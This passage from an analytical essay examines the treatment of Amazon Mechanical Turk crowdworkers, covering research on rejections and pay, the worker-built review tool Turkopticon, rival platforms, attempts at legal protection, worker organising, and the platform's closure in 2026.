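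Horton assigned the questions at random, so the comparison between the two groups is sound for the people who answered, but it is less clear whom they represent. Horton pointed out that workers with bad experiences might already have left, and that respondents might flatter requesters because a requester was asking. Only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% could take part, which excluded the worker in the invented example above. Horton thought the cutoff made little difference, because changing it in earlier experiments had hardly affected how many people took part.

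The wording of the question matters more than any of these points. Horton asked what share of requesters treated workers honestly and fairly, but a single requester could post hundreds of thousands of tasks. A worker could therefore truthfully call 90% of requesters fair and still meet the other 10% every day. The average answer was 69%, which means respondents thought about three in ten requesters did not treat workers honestly and fairly. Horton acknowledged that perceptions of fairness do not measure actual fairness.

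McInnis and colleagues collected 1,092 comments from 391 workers, of which 437 (40%) dealt with rejection. That share also depends on what they asked, because two of the eight topics they drew from Amazon's terms, the ownership of rejected work and rejection without pay, produced 303 of the 437 comments. Across the other six topics, 134 of 734 comments (18%) mentioned rejection. The researchers warned that unhappy workers may have been overrepresented, because 90% of participants rated their trust in Amazon at or below the midpoint of the scale.

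Hara and colleagues counted rejections directly, using a browser add-on that logged people's work between 2014 and 2017. They knew the outcome of about a million tasks (29.6% of those they analysed), of which requesters had rejected 0.6%. Workers had spent 240 hours on the rejected tasks and 33,130 hours on the approved ones. A requester who rejected one task in five, as in the invented example, was far from typical.

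The low pay came mostly from the prices requesters offered. When Hara and colleagues left out unpaid time altogether, their median hourly wage rose only from about $2 to $3.18. This counts against Silberman's attempt to trace low pay to the rejection rule.

Workers lost much more time on tasks they accepted and then returned without submitting. These tasks took up 45,778 hours, almost a third of all the time logged. Some workers may have returned tasks for fear of rejection, in which case the low rejection rate partly reflects their caution, but Hara and colleagues could not see why tasks were returned. The total also probably includes time when nobody was working. Half of the returned tasks took under half a minute, but the average was over six minutes, which suggests that a few sat open for hours.

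Even when only 0.6% of tasks are rejected, a few workers can be seriously harmed. Counting the hours spent on rejected tasks leaves out the work a person can no longer get afterwards, and an average over a million tasks would hide a requester who rejected everything one worker had done. Turkopticon, which became a worker-led non-profit after 2019, was still raising mass rejections and unfair account suspensions with Amazon. It gives no numbers, but workers who lost their accounts would be missing from any later survey or log.

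### What the authors wanted to find out

The authors imagined that if workers knew requesters' rejection rates, they could avoid requesters who rejected a lot, giving those requesters a reason to fix their software and answer their email. But a high rate might also mean that a requester's tasks attracted careless people. Some requesters might accept bad work to keep their rejection rates low, and make up for it by offering lower pay or admitting fewer workers. And as long as requesters could open new accounts, the worst of them could start again with a clean record.

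The authors also asked how scammers and spammers made money on Mechanical Turk, and how much. They suggested starting from existing research on the economics of internet fraud, hoping to make these markets less hospitable to it. Horton also wanted to know how common dubious tasks were, but warned that forcing Amazon to check every new task for spam might cost more than the profit on each transaction and so price all the work out of the market. One worker on Turker Nation suggested a cheaper method, in which Amazon would pause a task once a certain number of workers had reported it. The worker first proposed two reports, then ten or fifty because two might be too few.

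## The remedies the authors reviewed and what became of them

Only Amazon could publish requesters' rejection rates or pause a suspicious task. Workers and researchers tried what they could without its help, and *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* reviews these efforts: workers' own software and warnings, Turkopticon, rival platforms, and a lawyer's research into whether employment law could protect crowdworkers. The essay doesn't define the "tactics" in its title.

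### Workers' scripts and warning lists

Many of the workers' tools were browser scripts, small programs that changed how Mechanical Turk's pages looked or behaved. One script hid all tasks from requesters the worker wanted to avoid. Another kept a record of the worker's past jobs, which was useful for filing taxes and which Mechanical Turk did not preserve. Workers on Turker Nation also kept a "Hall of Fame/Shame" of requesters, which existed before Turkopticon.

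The tools had become more elaborate by 2016, when Silberman and Irani described them. A script called HIT Scraper searched many pages of the task list at once, filtered the results and formatted good tasks as forum posts. The busiest forum threads for sharing tasks received over a thousand posts in a day.

Scripts and warnings helped workers avoid requesters known for scams or unfair rejections. They also cut the unpaid time workers spent searching, which raised their effective wage. But these tools could not reverse a rejection, speed up a payment or make a requester offer more. Somebody usually had to lose money before anyone could post a warning, and newcomers who had not found the forums never saw the warnings.

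### How Turkopticon worked

Irani and Silberman built the first version of Turkopticon in a weekend in 2008, as a class project, and launched it in January 2009. The name plays on the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard might be watching at any moment, so prisoners behave as if one always is. Irani and Silberman hoped requesters would behave the same way.

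A worker who had installed the browser add-on used it like this:

1. The worker opened Mechanical Turk's task list. The add-on looked up each requester in Turkopticon's database and put a small arrow beside the requester's name.
2. Moving the mouse over the arrow brought up four average scores out of five. Communicativity meant how well the requester answered messages, generosity how well the tasks paid, fairness whether the requester rejected work only for good reason, and promptness how quickly the requester paid.
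3. If the scores did not settle the matter, the worker could click through to read individual reviews.
4. After doing a task, the worker could post a review, then edit it once the requester had approved or rejected the work.

The four scores matched four of the workers' main complaints: unanswered messages, low pay, arbitrary rejections and slow payment. Reviewers could also use the comments to warn about scams, broken forms and impossible time limits. But a bad review did not get a worker paid or restore their approval rate, and Turkopticon could not resolve complaints that Amazon ignored.

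The authors promised in 2010 that the next version of Turkopticon would calculate effective wages. An economist wrote code to collect the data, and a version released in 2010–2011 included it, but it was removed because of privacy concerns. According to Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), hourly pay eventually replaced the generosity score, partly because workers in different countries had different ideas of good pay.

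### How far workers could trust the reviews

Turkopticon had over 7,000 reviews of over 3,000 requesters in 2010, or only about two each. In the talk from around 2013, Silberman gave figures of almost 100,000 reviews and almost 22,000 requesters. By January 2016 it had 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, or about seven each.

About 35,000 people had the Turkopticon add-on in January 2016, but only 1,205 posted a review in the month to 17 January. Most people who posted in a given month wrote a single review, while one or two wrote more than a hundred. Irani later wrote that 20,000 workers a month had used Turkopticon "to write reviews" at its peak. This seems to be a slip, since she and Silberman had earlier given 20,000 as the number of monthly visitors.

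Reviewers also disagreed about what the scores meant. The form's instructions were to give whatever ratings best described their experience, which at first encouraged workers to discuss what counted as good treatment. By late 2013, one worker was complaining on Reddit about "incompetent users" who gave top marks to a task paying $1 for an hour's work. Readers then had to spend time opening the reviews and judging the reviewers, although Turkopticon was supposed to save them time.

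Turkopticon could not check whether a reviewer had done the task, or was a worker at all. Some requesters reviewed themselves. Some workers reportedly threatened requesters with bad reviews unless they paid for work that both sides knew was poor. Researchers on another project, Dynamo, found a way to link an outside account to a Mechanical Turk account, but one of them told Silberman and Irani in November 2015 that Amazon had disabled this method.

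Reviews could also seriously harm requesters. In 2012 a worker warned others about a graduate student who blocked workers. New academic requesters often used blocking only to stop anyone from answering a survey twice. Another worker later posted the student's personal details and urged people to complain to the companies the student dealt with. The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens a day. Silberman and Irani removed the details after a month of emails, and called the removal an unprecedented use of their power over the site.

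Turkopticon's reviews contained useful information. Economists who ran a field experiment in 2014 found that requesters with good reputations on the site paid effective wages about 40% higher than requesters with neutral or bad reputations. They also attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of requesters with bad reputations.

But well-reviewed requesters offered a limited number of tasks. If all workers looked for them, they would be competing for the same tasks, and pay would rise overall only if requesters improved. Some requesters did tell Silberman and Irani that they thought about bad reviews when deciding whether to reject work. Even so, median earnings in Hara and colleagues' logs were only about $2 an hour, although most professional crowdworkers seem to have used Turkopticon by then. Turkopticon probably did more to help individual workers find better tasks than to raise pay across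 the site.

### A free input for Amazon

Turkopticon was meant to draw attention to workers' problems and to press Amazon into building its own ratings of requesters. Amazon already had the data and could have shown actual rejection rates instead of a few workers' opinions. By 2010, some workers had told the authors that an outside database was no substitute for ratings from Amazon. Silberman expected Amazon to be so ashamed of being outdone by two graduate students that it would build something a thousand times better.

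After five years, Silberman said this had failed. Amazon had built no such system, and when asked why, an Amazon executive said that "the community handles the problems".

Silberman tried to explain this answer to members of IG Metall, a German trade union, at a meeting hosted by the manufacturer Siemens. Silberman asked them to imagine a Siemens factory where the workers paid for machine repairs out of their own wages. If someone asked why the company didn't pay, the managers would reply that the workers handled it. Everyone at the meeting laughed. Silberman's point was that Turkopticon worked in much the same way. It was a free service to workers, but it was also "a free input for Amazon", because it made conditions a little more bearable and so helped those conditions continue.

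The executive's answer supports part of this argument because it shows that Amazon treated the workers' tools as a reason not to act, but it doesn't show that Amazon would have acted without them. Silberman himself said Amazon could ignore complaints because Mechanical Turk had few rivals, many workers needed the money, others did not much mind, and plenty of people could replace anyone who left. All of that would have been true without Turkopticon. Removing the add-on would certainly have hurt the workers who relied on it, with only a chance that Amazon would respond.

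Publicity also had drawbacks. Kristy Milland, who ran Turker Nation, told Irani and Silberman that articles about "digital sweatshops" had brought in new requesters expecting to pay very little. Other articles presented the two designers as the workers' rescuers and barely mentioned what workers had built themselves. One worker, known as Miku, had been running a copy of Turkopticon for use when the main site was slow, and Irani and Silberman only found out in 2013. When a start-up offered to buy Turkopticon, they refused because workers had written the reviews that made it valuable.

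### Rival platforms

A rival platform could in principle address every problem on the workers' list, because its owner would set the rules. CloudCrowd, launched in September 2009, advertised itself as a "worker-friendly" alternative. Its chief executive, Alex Edelstein, told workers on a forum that it would have a more efficient interface, pay through PayPal and use "credibility" ratings instead of approval rates.

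PayPal would have helped workers who wanted to be paid in something other than dollars or rupees. It is less clear whether the credibility ratings would have helped, because a rating that counted unfair rejections could harm workers as much as an approval rate. The XRDS essay doesn't explain how the ratings were calculated, and it relies on Edelstein's promises, with no results from workers.

New marketplaces also have trouble getting started, because workers go where there are tasks and requesters go where there are workers. In the 2013 talk, Silberman cited the economist Alvin Roth's rule that a marketplace needs "thickness", meaning that it must attract enough of its potential traders. A platform can avoid part of this problem by recruiting its own workforce. The XRDS essay mentions a closed platform, described by Shailesh Kochhar and colleagues in 2010, that succeeded by building longer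 relationships with its workers. But a closed platform doesn't help people it doesn't admit, and many workers were drawn to Mechanical Turk because they had few other ways to earn money.

By 2013 Silberman had come to doubt that pressure on Amazon would ever work, and thought a new market might be necessary. One proposed first step was a separate website where workers could find Mechanical Turk tasks, filter them by requesters' records, and vote on new features.

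### The law, and workers who did not want its help

Alek Felstiner, a labour lawyer, asked what legal responsibilities, if any, the companies running crowdwork sites had. Felstiner's 2010 working paper explored the difficulty of applying employment law to them. Employee status would entitle American crowdworkers to a minimum wage, even for time spent on answers the requester rejected. That would address low pay and much of the harm from rejection, but it would do less about scams or unanswered messages. An American law would also not obviously protect workers in India.

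In 2012 Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower, a company that posted tasks on Mechanical Turk for its clients. He argued that CrowdFlower controlled the work so closely that the workers were legally employees, and that it paid them less than the minimum wage. The parties settled in July 2015, which left open whether the workers were employees. CrowdFlower's co-founder Lukas Biewald had helped collect Turkopticon's first reviews, believing at the time that CrowdFlower was one of the better requesters.

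Irani thinks Mechanical Turk workers would have a harder time with such a case than Uber drivers, because they work for many different requesters. They could argue that Amazon and the requester are joint employers. But cases like this can take years or even decades, so they are little help to workers who need next week's pay.

Many workers did not want this kind of help. When the economist Nancy Folbre called for living wages for crowdworkers in a 2013 *New York Times* blog post, Turker Nation's administrator, known as spamgirl, asked journalists to leave workers alone. She wrote that if laws set hourly wages, "requesters will flee for the hills". Another member, responding to a professor who suggested that national policy might be needed, predicted that regulation would reduce workers' pay.

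These fears were reasonable. Since almost all workers earned less than the federal minimum wage, a legal minimum would have affected most of the work on the site. The low-paying requesters who posted much of that work would have had to pay more, automate it or go elsewhere. CrowdFlower stopped posting on Mechanical Turk in late 2013, the year after Otey sued, and turned to other sources of labour. Silberman and Irani do not say whether the lawsuit was the reason.

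In the 2013 newsletter, Silberman agreed that workers probably opposed reform because they feared losing work and pay, and that it would be very hard to set a wage floor in a global market. But Silberman didn't think their opposition meant they were content. When spamgirl was asked in 2010 where she would be in ten years, she hoped she wouldn't even remember Mechanical Turk. She loved the work, but had to work "so hard to make enough just to EAT".

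Silberman quoted the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the misery of being exploited can be nothing compared to that of not being exploited at all. Crowdwork was far better than nothing, Silberman argued, but far worse than it could be. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks workers' opposition proves that conditions were fine. It doesn't resolve spamgirl's practical worry, because a law meant to improve the work could still leave her with less of it. Silberman preferred to study the problem properly and then build better markets.

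### Turkopticon under the workers

By 2019 Irani had grown tired of maintaining Turkopticon. Volunteers were burning out, Amazon had not addressed the causes of workers' complaints, and ten years of sharing reviews had not led workers to organise. Irani found a grant and invited everyone who had contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part. They decided to spend the money on training workers and their allies as organisers instead of hiring an organiser from outside. From then on, only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions.

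The job of running the software was harder to hand over. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming, but the site depended on several layers of technology that would have taken years to master. An attempt to rebuild it with off-the-shelf tools also failed. In the end, software engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition volunteered to maintain it under the workers' direction.

The new organisers surveyed workers in 2020 to find an issue that workers agreed on. They avoided minimum pay, which was divisive, and chose mass rejections, in which a requester rejects a whole batch of work. Sherry Stanley, Turkopticon's first lead organiser, had once done about 80 simple tasks, and the requester rejected them all. Neither the requester nor Amazon replied to her emails.

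In a 2021 petition, the organisers asked Amazon to limit how many of these rejections could count against a worker's approval rate, suggesting ten a day. The worker in the earlier example had 480 approvals out of 500 and then lost 20 more tasks to a broken form. With the limit, that worker's approval rate would fall to 94.1% instead of 92.3%, and getting back to 95% would take 90 approvals in a row instead of 280. The worker would still not be paid for the 20 tasks. The organisers accepted that requesters needed to be able to reject work, because some workers did it badly.

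A few thousand people signed, and Amazon met the organisers but did not make the change. The organisers brought a worker to their last meeting who could no longer get work because of a mass rejection. Krista Pawloski, one of the organisers, said Amazon admitted the rejections were unfair but claimed it could not remove them from workers' records.

In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of a coding error. The organisers report that Amazon acknowledged the mistake six months later but refused to compensate anyone. Paying for all the tasks would have cost $700. Amazon also did not repair the workers' approval rates, which might have mattered more to them than the money.

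The organisers had more success with individual cases. They set up a system for helping workers whose accounts Amazon had suspended by mistake, and Pawloski, in an article for the magazine In These Times called *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, writes that it helped over 1,000 people. They also sent Amazon a weekly report on badly behaved requesters. The report gave workers a way to reach the company, but it also fits Silberman's complaint about free inputs, because an organisation funded by grants and donations was helping Amazon police its marketplace.

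Irani took part in the events, and the account relies largely on Turkopticon's own publications and does not include Amazon's side. But Irani acknowledges that the campaigns did not achieve their demands, and values them mainly for the alliances workers formed. In 2024 the organisers extended their work to people doing similar jobs on other platforms, because Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labelled data for AI.

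### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon gave almost no reason for closing Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. It wrote that it regularly evaluated its services and had made the decision "following an assessment". Kauffman, by then a Turkopticon organiser, said that only some users saw the announcement on the site in late August and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from each other. Amazon emailed everyone on 27 August.

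Schlosser (2026), in *'Losing a piece of my life'*, reported nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums. Dozens of workers contacted Pawloski, and they laughed together about their favourite jobs. Hers was helping to train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images, for an effort to track child labour. They also remembered moderation work that exposed many of them to hundreds of disturbing images. Pawloski called the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected". Kauffman was angrier and accused technology companies of building businesses on exploited workers, then walking away when the model no longer suited them.

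TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* linked the closure to AI changing the kind of work people used to do. Pawloski thought Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for years while competitors such as Prolific and Appen took its business. These explanations are plausible and could both be right, but neither comes with evidence of how Amazon made the decision.

Kauffman pointed out that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law protecting data workers, so Mechanical Turk closed without the kind of wage law that spamgirl had feared. Its closure therefore doesn't settle whether such a law would have done harm. The rise of competitors also doesn't show that workers found the better market Silberman had hoped for, since a platform can win business from requesters without treating workers any better.

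Turkopticon's database held more than half a million reviews by the end. The reviews were tied to requesters' Mechanical Turk accounts, so workers who moved to other platforms could not simply take the reviews with them.
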